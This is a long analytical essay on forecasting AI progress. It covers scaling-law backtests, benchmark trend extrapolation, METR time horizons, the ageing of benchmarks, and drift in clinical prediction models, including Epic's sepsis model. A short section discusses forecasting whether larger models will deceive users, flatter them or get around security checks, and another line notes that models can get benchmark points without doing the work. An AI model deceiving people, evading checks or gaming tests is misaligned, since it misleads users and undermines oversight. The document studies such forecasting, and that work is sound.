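These ratios are much smaller than the factor of 1,000 for GPT-4 on HumanEval, but the forecasters here had to predict where a trend would begin, whereas OpenAI was extending one already under way.

The study has the usual weakness of a backtest, because the larger models already existed and the researchers compared several formulas on the same four tasks. A margin of 0.1 in loss can also correspond to a large difference in model size. When Snell and colleagues applied the method to LLaMA 2 and a hard programming test, they predicted a jump at a loss only 0.15 below that of the largest model. They calculated that reaching that loss would take about 325 billion parameters instead of 70 billion, with a plausible range of 250 to 500 billion. They had no LLaMA 2 model of that size to test the forecast.

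### Tendencies as well as skills

All of these experiments concern what a larger model will be able to do. Small models are probably a worse guide to whether a larger model will tend to flatter users, deceive them or ignore restrictions.

Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a model's skills and tendencies come largely from different stages of training. OpenAI found that GPT-4 did about equally well on multiple-choice exam questions before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a later stage in which people's ratings shape how the model responds. A forecast of its exam scores based on pretraining would therefore have remained roughly correct. But within months of its release, GPT-4 was answering far fewer sensitive questions directly, and a forecast of refusals based only on pretraining compute could not have predicted that change.

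A developer could predict how often a large model will misbehave by putting small models through all the planned stages of training, measuring how often each one misbehaves, and fitting a curve of that rate against model size. The later stages would have to be the same for every model, including the large one, and the developer would need thousands of replies from each model to measure uncommon behaviour. The forecast should also be more accurate than simply assuming that the large model will misbehave as often as the largest small one.

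This would still miss tendencies that depend on skills the small models lack. A model that can't find a way around a security check will never do so, whether or not it would if it could. Its rate of zero is as uninformative as a chance-level score on a hard test. Small models might also not show emergent misalignment, if it is as rare in them as some of the evidence suggests.

TruthfulQA tests models with questions designed to elicit popular falsehoods. Wei and colleagues report that Google DeepMind's Gopher models did no better than chance on it until they reached 280 billion parameters, when the score jumped to more than 20% above chance. A developer with only the smaller models would have had no sign of this improvement. The result is weak evidence about honesty, because a model can fail the test either by repeating a falsehood it could have recognised or by not knowing the truth.

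The fine-tuning method is hard to apply to tendencies. Snell and colleagues mention deception and biological risk among their reasons for wanting such forecasts, but they tested the method on knowledge, mathematics, grammar and programming. Training a small model on examples of deception would make it more deceptive, so the experiment would show how readily the model learns to deceive, not how often a larger model would deceive without such training.

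Early checkpoints, the versions of a model saved partway through training, avoid some of these problems because they come from the same run as the finished model. They work well for skills. Snell and colleagues found that models of different sizes had similar scores when their losses were equal, and *DataDecide* found that partly trained models were as useful as smaller finished models that used the same compute. The results for tendencies are less encouraging. Trait directions from early in training can still steer the finished model. This suggests that the model represents a trait early on, but it doesn't show how often the finished model will display that trait. The trait monitor that Nghiem and colleagues used during harmful fine-tuning rarely gave advance warning.

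A more direct test would use the same set of replayed user conversations on every checkpoint, including those from the later stages of training. Before training ended, the developer would register a forecast for the finished model, then compare it with that model's replies. The developer would not have to wait for the model's release, so it could repeat the test with every model it trains, including those it never sells.

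## Predicting later models from the trend of earlier ones

Outsiders can estimate how later models will perform by plotting the results of models already released and extending the line. They can do this without access to training runs, whereas they can't train small versions of next year's models. The method assumes that progress will continue at its recent pace, whatever is causing it.

### Six routes to a benchmark score

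Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of extending the line. Each starts from either a model's release date or the compute used to train it. Two of them fit an S-shaped curve directly from that number to a benchmark score. The other four first predict a measure of general capability, then convert it into a score:

$$z = cx + d, \qquad y = \sigma(ez + f).$$

Here $x$ is the date or the logarithm of the compute, $z$ is the capability measure, $y$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The forecaster fits the other four parameters to data from past models.

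One capability measure was a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, which is based on visitors' votes. The other was a weighted average of the model's scores on several benchmarks, with weights chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible.

Suppose the best Elo rating was 1,300 in January 2025 and had been rising by 130 points a year. Suppose also that past scores fit $\sigma((\text{Elo} - 1300)/100)$. The forecast rating for January 2026 is then 1,430, which gives a score of $\sigma(1.3)$, or 79%. Another year at the same pace would add only 14 percentage points to the score, because the curve flattens near the top.

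The researchers backtested the six routes on 38 models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size, fitted each route to the first group and predicted the second. They then used the first two groups to predict the third, and the first three to predict the fourth. With this "expanding window", each forecast uses only data from earlier models. They scored the forecasts only on frontier models, those that set a new record when they were released. The table shows the root-mean-square error in percentage points, which measures the typical error but gives large errors extra weight.

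| Route to the benchmark score | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the benchmark average | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The two best methods start from the release date, which Pimpale and colleagues suggest stands in for both growing compute and better training methods. For their real forecasts, they used the release date to predict a model's Elo rating, then used that rating to predict its score. Using the benchmark average instead of Elo gave a smaller error, but they chose Elo because almost every leading model has a rating, while not all have scores on the same benchmarks.

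Small differences in this table mean little. The backtest is weak evidence about forecasts a year ahead, because there were few frontier models and some of the test windows covered only two months. The paper also compares the routes only with one another, not with a baseline that assumes no change.

### Forecasts for the end of 2025

The published forecasts covered three tests of agents. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real problems from software projects, and Cybench has tasks from professional hacking competitions. RE-Bench has seven machine-learning engineering problems, where a score of 0 matches the starting code and a score of 1 matches human experts.

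Because better harnesses raise scores so much, Pimpale and colleagues made separate forecasts for their own simple harness and for the best public ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in the simple harness and 62% in the best public one. For January 2026 they predicted 54% with the simple harness and 87% with the best public one (another passage of the paper gives 55% and 85%). On Cybench they predicted 55% and 66%. For RE-Bench they had only METR's results, which involved little elicitation, and predicted a score of 0.73.

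Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the scores that models reached and the predictions of 421 people who answered an AI Digest survey. Most of them worked in AI or had studied it, usually for five years or less. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Benchmark | Best score, end of 2024 | Trend forecast (best harness where available) | Median survey forecast | Best score, end of 2025 |
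|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 62% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | None | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, or 24% with o3 | None | 40% | 40.7% |

On all three benchmarks, the trend forecasts were more accurate than a no-change baseline, which repeats the earlier scores. They missed by 6 points, 16 points and 0.40, while the baseline would have missed by 19 points, 47 points and 0.52. The advantage on SWE-bench Verified is less certain, because OpenAI had already announced a score of 71.7% for its o3 model, and a baseline starting from that score would have missed by only 9 points. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* leaves out the o3 score because that score counted the best of five attempts.

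On RE-Bench, Pimpale and colleagues expected agents to match the experts around December 2026, about a year later than they did. Their 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, so wide that the actual date was very likely to fall within it. The comparison is also uneven, because Gemini 3 Pro's score of 1.13 came from only five of the seven tasks. Still, the researchers had warned that their forecasts might be too low because most of their data predated reasoning models, which use far more compute while answering.

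The survey's median forecast was about as accurate as the trend on the first two benchmarks and much more accurate on RE-Bench. Respondents could take account of o3, a reasoning model, whereas the trend line was based only on older models. They could also overreact to o3. On FrontierMath, the median forecast made before o3 was about 30% below the eventual score, and the median made afterwards was about 10% above it.

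The forecasters underestimated the Cybench score by 20 points. Judging by their comments, Epoch AI thinks many of them either judged the test to be hard without extending its trend or expected developers to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test. Staff of the AI Futures Project, known for the fast-progress scenario *AI 2027*, did better on Cybench. According to the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, three of them finished 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413, but their worst results came from expecting too much progress on SWE-bench Verified or RE-Bench.

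Some forecasters also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Between 76% and 87% of these ranges contained the answer for four of the five benchmarks, and 70% did for Cybench. This suggests good calibration, but only weakly, because the hundreds of ranges cover just five outcomes, and one surprising outcome can make most forecasters wrong at the same time.

Forecasts about the wider world were less accurate. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the outcome was $30.4 billion, 1.9 times the forecast. The forecast was still much more accurate than assuming no change from $4.7 billion. Forecasters also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem. The result was about 0.6%, so assuming no change from about 0.4% at the time of the forecasts would have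 been much more accurate.

Expert panels need questions whose answers can be scored later. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel asked experts about scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. A reader of *Introducing LEAP* objected that the institute had reported the answers as the chance of each scenario happening, when the question was which scenario would match reality best. The institute agreed to correct this. One scenario could be the best match even if none of them matched well, so the two readings could give a forecaster very different scores.

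### Extending METR's time horizons

METR's original paper on time horizons found that they doubled about every 207 days. If a model has a horizon of $h_0$ today and the doubling time is $d$ days, the forecast for $t$ days later is

$$h(t) = h_0 \times 2^{t/d}.$$

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 346 days later, and *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) gives its horizon as about 12 hours. The next table compares that figure with the predictions from different doubling times.

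| Forecast | Doubling time | Predicted horizon | Multiplicative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | None | 1 hour | 12 |
| Original paper's trend | 207 days | 3.2 hours | 3.8 |
| Trend since 2023, fitted in January 2026 | 131 days | 6.2 hours | 1.9 |
| Trend since 2024, fitted in January 2026 | 89 days | 15 hours | 1.2 |

Only the forecasts in the first two rows could have been made in early 2025. The 89-day trend was fitted to data that already included most of that year's models, so its small error mainly reflects a good fit to known results. The figures are also not strictly comparable, because METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting on March 3, 2026. The 60 minutes and the fitted doubling times date from before the correction, and the 12 hours from after it. But only a very large mistake could explain an error of 3.8.

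*METR time horizons now 10x year* says the original report noted that horizons might have been doubling faster since 2024, every three to five months, although this estimate rested on six data points. Extrapolating at that pace would have given a horizon of 5 to 14 hours for Opus 4.6. Extrapolating from the longer record, which seemed safer, would have given a less accurate forecast.

A fairer test of the 89-day trend starts from Claude Opus 4.5, one of the last models it included. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours and came out 73 days before Opus 4.6. The trend therefore predicts a horizon of 9.4 hours for Opus 4.6, which is off by a factor of about 1.3, compared with 2.3 if we assume no change from Opus 4.5. The trend did better, but this is weak evidence for it, because the 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 2.8 to 12.2 hours, and measurement noise alone could account for most of the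 difference between the two models.

Expectations of a sudden jump were also wrong. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), the researcher Ryan Greenblatt recalls arguments for very fast progress that might have meant an 8-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over 2 hours.

### When the past changes too

In January 2026, METR revised its set of tasks and remeasured 14 models. GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, while those of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. These changes made the trend line steeper, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. If the forecast for Opus 4.6 starts from a horizon of 60 minutes, the change in doubling time alone raises it from 9 hours to 15.

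The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a LessWrong post by ErnestScribbler, reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. METR usually averages the times of people who succeeded. Including failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people could change them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time, however, never changed by more than 10%.

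If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon doubles, but the ratio between one model's horizon and the next stays the same, so the trend does not change. The trend would change if the error grew with task length, for example because METR gave the hardest tasks to its fastest people. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

Time horizons can also double at a steady rate while ability improves unevenly. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with little improvement, while the next tenfold increase, to 5 hours,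 took much more. Some of the fast growth around 2024 may have come from models passing through this 2-to-30-minute range, which can happen only once.

### How tests age

METR's tasks have also become too easy for the best models. To locate a model's horizon, testers need some tasks that it usually completes and some that it usually fails. If a model succeeds on most of the longest tasks, the curve reaches 50% beyond the data, and a few results can move that point by many hours. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its January set. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and began to warn that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

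Some forecasts are impossible to score with the tasks available. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher writes that the old trend implied a time horizon of slightly under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and that forecasts made a month earlier already felt much too conservative. With the tasks METR then had, it would be hard to tell a 20-hour horizon from a 60-hour one.

Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* points out that a benchmark separates models only while their scores are in the middle of its range. Two models that both score 0%, or both score 100%, may differ greatly in ability. As scores near the maximum, their trend has to flatten, even if the models are improving as fast as ever.

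The highest achievable score may also be below 100%. Epoch AI cites estimates that 5–10% of the questions in SWE-bench Verified are faulty, and all the models it had tested could together solve only 87%. Pimpale and colleagues assumed that scores on this benchmark could approach 100%. METR also removed 15 of its own tasks in January and changed 53, mostly because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was wrong, or a model could easily get the points without doing the work.

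Fixing a test improves it, but later scores are then no longer comparable with earlier ones. A revision of OSWorld in July 2025 changed most of its tasks, and a tenth of them rely on live web pages. The rise in OSWorld scores from 24.5% to 72.6% therefore reflects both better models and a different test. Scores can also depend on who runs the test. FrontierMath's starting score of about 24% for o3 came from OpenAI, while Epoch AI's highest result for o3 was 18.7%.

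Leaked questions can also inflate scores, so METR keeps some tasks private and tests open models only through hosts that store no data. These precautions don't stop developers from training on similar problems, which several forecasters expected them to do for SWE-bench Verified.

New tests cost more as models improve, because the tasks have to be longer and someone has to pay people to do them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* reports that many academics were shocked in 2024 when a set of science questions cost $100,000.

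*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, appeared on November 20. It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that required judgment. For example, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. A trend from tasks that a program can grade would not have predicted that result.

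### Linking tests on one scale

When models approach the maximum score on a test, forecasters can continue the trend with a harder test if some models have taken both. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) links many tests at once in this way. It gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a steepness, and relates these to scores using the same rising curve as educational testing.

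With two invented tests of equal steepness, the score is $\sigma(\text{capability} - \text{difficulty})$. We can set the difficulty of the easy test to 0.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | Not taken | 0 |
| Middle | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| New | Not taken | 73% | 4 |

The middle model's 88% on the easy test puts its capability at 2. Its 27% on the hard test puts that test's difficulty 1 unit higher, at 3. The new model's 73% on the hard test puts its capability 1 unit above the test's difficulty, at 4. We can now compare the old and new models even though they have no test in common, and predict that the old one would score about 5% on the hard test.

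The comparison between the old and new models depends on estimating the middle model's capability correctly. Suppose its developer had trained it on questions like those in the easy test, which inflated its score, and its real capability was 1. The hard test's difficulty would then be 2 and the new model's capability 3, so the comparison would have exaggerated the progress from the old model to the new one by a third.

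The Epoch Capabilities Index reduces this risk by using many links. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025*, it draws on more than three dozen benchmarks and requires at least four scores for each model, so an oddity in one test has little effect. The index would still be misleading if developers trained for most of the tests, or if models became better at programming and worse at something the tests leave out. Combining the scores into a single number relies on the assumption that the abilities behind all the tests rise and fall together.

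It also assumes that equal steps on the scale are equal gains in ability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no available measure justifies this. Benchmark results may show that one model is better than another without showing how much better. In the example, capabilities of 0, 2 and 4 look like steady progress. Relabelling them as 1, 4 and 16 would keep the same order but look like acceleration. Analysts choose between these scales when they choose to fit a logistic curve.

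That matters a great deal for claims that progress is speeding up, but less for predicting scores, because the forecaster converts the index back into a benchmark result. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration on several measures around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

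### The index, unreleased models and real work

Since late 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year. OpenAI's own version of the index rose at a rate of 16.4 points a year from August 2025, according to the Russian site iXBT (*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, 2026). At that rate, a forecast of 14 points would have been 2.4 points too low after a year, which is a small error for a forecast based on a trend.

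The same approach would have underestimated the progress of Anthropic's models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) included models that the company had not released. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), progress on Anthropic's version of the index was 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), so extending the earlier line would have predicted only about half of the year's gain.

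Experts also underestimated the acceleration here. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3. METR attributes most of the increase to AI. Even if AI caused just half of it, AI would have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.45. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. The acceleration may also have other causes. Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that much of Anthropic's public gain came from catching up with its rivals.

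Detailed scenarios have a mixed record. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* puts real progress on one measure at between 0.66 and 1.04 times the predicted pace, depending on which of the project's models is used. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the scenario's figure, but AI sped up research less than the scenario assumed.

Naam's main complaint is that benchmark trends overestimate what AI systems can do in real work. Among the models METR tested, 5 points on Epoch AI's index corresponded to about one doubling of the 80% time horizon, the length of tasks a model completes 80% of the time. Forecasters therefore use the index to estimate horizons that nobody has measured. Using data from inside two companies, Naam puts the 80% horizon for agents on research tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The estimates from the index were 33 and 41 times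 as long.

Part of that gap arises because METR times skilled people who are new to a task, and somebody who already knows the project may be up to ten times faster. Adjusting for this would still leave the estimates three or four times too long. The rest of the gap probably comes from messier work, with vague instructions and no automatic check of the result.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for real tasks by length. From March to October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, which suggests that their time horizon at least doubled in seven months. But they still failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, eight months after Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours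 on METR's tasks. OpenAI also warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved. The true improvement was larger than these rates suggest if the researchers handed over harder work, and smaller if they learned to pick tasks that suit agents.

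## Clinical prediction models followed for years

Hospitals have long used statistical models to predict patients' risks, and they record what happens to those patients. Medicine therefore has some of the longest records of how models perform after their first test. A hospital often keeps the same prediction model for years while its patients, treatments and record-keeping change, whereas the provider of a hosted language model may change the model itself without notice. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, argue that every clinical prediction model has an expiry date, usually an unstated one.

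### Ranking patients and stating their risk

A clinical prediction model estimates the probability of an event, such as dying in hospital, from facts such as a patient's age, diagnoses and blood results. Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients by risk. Researchers usually measure it with the AUC (area under the curve), also called the c-statistic. This is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who went on to have the event than to one who did not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

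Calibration is how well the stated risks match what happens. If a model gives 1,000 patients a 10% risk each, about 100 of them should have the event.

A model can keep its discrimination and lose its calibration. Suppose that a hospital has three equally large groups of patients and that better care later halves every risk:

| Group | Risk stated by the model | Actual rate at first | Actual rate later |
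|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| Middle | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| High risk | 30% | 30% | 15% |

The model still ranks the groups correctly, and its AUC falls only from 0.76 to 0.74, but every stated risk is now wrong by a factor of two. If the hospital gives an unpleasant treatment to anyone with a stated risk of at least 10%, it will keep treating the middle group, whose real risk is only 5%.

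### Nine years of kidney-injury predictions

Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, observed this pattern in real data. They built seven models to predict whether a patient will develop a kidney injury in hospital, using data from patients admitted to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals in 2003. Some were regressions, which add up weighted risk factors, and others used machine-learning methods such as neural networks and random forests (averages of many decision trees). They then tested each model, unchanged, on admissions from the next nine years.

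All seven models kept their discrimination, with AUCs of roughly 0.75 according to Van Calster and colleagues, but all overestimated the risk. The overestimate grew over time for the regressions and stayed small and stable for the random forest and the neural network.

Part of the cause was that kidney injuries became rarer, falling from 7.7% to 6.2% of admissions. A model that kept predicting the original average would have overestimated the risk by 24%. Patients were also older, took more medicines, and were more likely to have diabetes or a history of cancer. An evaluator who had tested these models in 2003 could have relied on the AUC for nine years, but not on the risks predicted by the regression models.

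The error was larger for EuroSCORE, a model that predicts whether a patient will die in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, EuroSCORE predicted an average death rate of 5.6% and the actual rate was 4.1%. By the end, it predicted 7.6% and the actual rate was 2.8%, so the ratio of predicted to actual deaths had risen from 1.4 to 2.7. The predictions rose because patients were older and more likely to have had a recent heart attack. Surgeons may have been more willing to operate on such patients because anaesthesia and aftercare had improved. The AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, with no steady decline.

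Other models held up better. Davis's thesis, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (2017), also covers models that predict death within 30 days of admission. Among these, one type of regression drifted no more than the random forest, so the advantage of machine learning in the kidney study does not always hold. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) followed models for kidney injury, sepsis and delirium and found that their AUCs stayed stable over the years. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium, but not enough to affect how useful the models were for making decisions.

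### The Epic Sepsis Model in Michigan

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes medical-records software, released a model for predicting sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model scores each patient every 15 minutes and alerts staff if the score is high enough.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the scores from 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays (7%). The AUC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. With alerts at a score of 6 or more, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only about one in eight flagged stays involved sepsis. The model identified just 183 patients with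 sepsis whom doctors had not already treated promptly with antibiotics, the group for whom a warning matters most.

Epic and the Michigan researchers had measured different things, so the comparison doesn't show that the model got worse after release. Wong told MedCity News (2021) that Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. A model built this way learns to predict which patients the hospital will bill for sepsis. Epic replied that its model still helped clinicians to intervene early. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and attributes the disagreement to the definition of sepsis and its timing.

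Epic's results may have overstated the model's performance because its inputs included antibiotic orders, which doctors often write when they already suspect an infection. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports a later study that used only data from before a patient's tests or treatment. On that data, the model did no better than chance.

### Time or a different hospital

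The Michigan study also tested the model at a new hospital, and such a move can lower accuracy from the first day. For example, a model might have an AUC of 0.80 at its developer's hospital in 2015 and 0.65 at another hospital in 2019. If it still scores 0.79 at the first hospital in 2019, only 0.01 of the fall is due to time. Without that third measurement, nobody can tell how much of the fall is due to time and how much to the move. Davis and colleagues could attribute the changes they found to time because they stayed within one national hospital system.

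Even the part of the drop due to the move may not reflect a fault in the model, because patients who resemble one another are harder to rank. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 104 heart disease models whose median AUC fell from 0.76 on the original data to 0.64 on new data. About a third of that fall came from the new patients being more alike.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, February 2026) provides a better comparison. It covers 227,091 visits to four US health systems between 2023 and 2025. All four had switched to the second version of Epic's model, but the first version still calculated scores without sending alerts. Its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four systems. They used the same model and the same definition of sepsis within about 18 months of one another, so most of this range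 must come from differences between the hospitals and their patients. The range is as wide as many gaps that people might blame on ageing. The figures aren't directly comparable with the 0.63 from 2018–2019, because the new study defined sepsis differently and included people who had only visited an emergency department.

Epic's second version uses a different method and a different definition of sepsis, and each health system tunes it on its own past patients. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86, and this time the outside results were similar or better:

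| Health system | AUC | Score that catches 60% of sepsis cases | Share of flagged visits with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

A good AUC isn't enough, as the third column shows. If Michigan had copied Emory's alert threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and probably far fewer. The researchers collected the data right after each system switched, so the results don't show how long the local tuning will last.

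A model can also rank patients by risk well at a new hospital while its risk estimates are wrong from the start. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* (2026) describes a thyroid-cancer model that had an AUC of nearly 0.90 at a second centre, but only 61% as many patients there had the outcome as the model predicted.

### How often models get worse with age

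Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, looked for ageing across several fields. They took 32 datasets and applied four standard methods to each, which gave 128 pairs. For each pair they simulated thousands of deployments. They chose a random date $t_0$, trained a model on the year of data before it, waited a random number of days $dT$ and tested the model on new data. They then calculated

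$$E_{\text{rel}} = \frac{\text{MSE}(t_0 + dT)}{\text{MSE}(t_0)},$$

where MSE is the average squared error. A value of 1 means that the model is as accurate as when it was new, and 2 means that its squared error has doubled.

The paper's main result is that models got worse with age in 91% of the pairs. This figure is hard to use, because the paper doesn't say how much worse a model had to get to count. It is also weak evidence about clinical risk, because only 4 of the 32 datasets came from hospitals, and the models for those predicted how long outpatients would wait for an examination. The other models predicted the weather, flight delays and share prices.

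Some models stayed accurate for several years. On one dataset, a neural network did well for a year and then failed badly, while a regression trained on the same data stayed accurate. Davis and colleagues found the opposite for kidney injury, so the type of model alone is a poor guide to how long it will stay accurate. In other cases the typical error hardly changed but the worst errors grew, which an average would hide.

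Some errors also rose and fell over a 365-day cycle, even in hospital and airport data with no obvious seasonal pattern. A model might therefore appear to have deteriorated after six months and then improved after a year. To measure ageing, evaluators should compare the same months in different years.

Vela and colleagues suggest measuring the share of simulated deployments in which a model's squared error at a given age is still less than double its starting value. This measure is useful for deciding how long to trust a model, and a developer can estimate it from past data before release, provided that the future changes in roughly the way the past did.

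### When a warning prevents the event

Davis and colleagues tested their models on old records, so no doctor had acted on the predictions. Once a hospital uses a model, doctors who act on its warnings can change the outcomes it predicts.

Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without treatment, 40 of the flagged patients and 10 of the others would have a heart attack. Staff respond to the alerts and prevent 30 of the 40 heart attacks among the flagged patients.

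| Measure | If nobody acted | After staff acted |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks among flagged patients | 40 | 10 |
| Heart attacks among other patients | 10 | 10 |
| Share of alerts followed by a heart attack | 40% | 10% |
| Share of heart attacks that the model flagged | 80% | 50% |

The model prevented 30 heart attacks, but it seems to have become much worse on both measures. A hospital that trusted the second column might retrain the model or switch it off.

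In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this effect with a published hospital model. The model's AUC fell further when clinicians acted on alerts more often and when the treatment worked better, although the model hadn't changed. In another simulation, treatment became 16 percentage points more common after the model was introduced, which made the share of alerts followed by the event look about 65% lower than it really was.

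Their preprint proposes a correction. If alerts are the only way in which the model affects treatment, then the share of alerts that would have been right without any action is

$$P(D \mid A) - \frac{CE}{P(A)},$$

where $P(D \mid A)$ is the share of flagged patients who had the event, $P(A)$ is the share of all patients whom the model flagged, and $CE$ is the change in the overall event rate that the model caused. In the example, the overall rate fell from 5% to 2%, so $CE$ is −0.03. The corrected share is 0.10 + 0.03/0.10, or 40%, which is right.

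$CE$ is hard to estimate because nobody observes what would have happened without the alerts. Ansari and colleagues estimate it from how much more often clinicians treat patients once the model is in use and how much the treatment reduces risk. Their correction worked well in simulations, but in a real hospital doctors tend to treat the sickest patients, which makes the benefit of treatment hard to estimate without a trial. An error in that estimate would also make the model's corrected score wrong. The method covers only models that make a single yes-or-no prediction per patient, so it can't be used for a model that updates its prediction every 15 minutes.

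Hospitals could withhold the alerts for randomly chosen patients to see more clearly what happens when nobody acts on the model. But if the alerts help, those patients lose the benefit, which becomes harder to justify once the model is part of normal care. Hospitals can instead track what they care about most, whether patients do better overall. However, an improvement may have another cause, and a lack of improvement may only mean that staff ignore the alerts.

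New alerts from the sepsis model might have led doctors to order more antibiotics and cultures, which were part of the definition of sepsis and could have made the model look more accurate than it was. In their 2026 study, Wong and colleagues checked for this indirectly and found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the switch to the second version. They also noted that staff at all four systems had already been receiving alerts from the first version, so the switch was less disruptive than introducing a completely new system. Testing both versions without showing staff the alerts would have been better, but the hospitals depended on them.

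### When harm makes a model look accurate

Acting on a prediction can also make it come true. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of radiotherapy for patients with late-stage cancer. A hospital that used to treat everybody wants to spare some patients the side effects. It builds a model to predict who will survive for six months and treats only those with good prospects. The model predicts poor survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so they no longer get radiotherapy, although they would have benefited most because these tumours respond better to it.

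As an invented example, suppose that the two groups are equally large and that 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 40% of those with fast-growing ones used to survive for six months. Without radiotherapy, survival in the fast-growing group falls to 20%. The model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the groups' survival rates now differ more. Anyone monitoring only the AUC would conclude that the model had improved.

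A rising AUC can accompany better or worse patient outcomes, depending on what the hospital did before and whom it now treats. If the hospital had previously treated nobody, the same rule would have helped the patients with slow-growing tumours, and the AUC would still have risen. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove, for a simplified setting, that a model well calibrated before and after a hospital starts using it cannot have changed any outcomes, and so was useless for choosing treatments. Good calibration after release is therefore not always the right goal for a model meant to change what doctors do.

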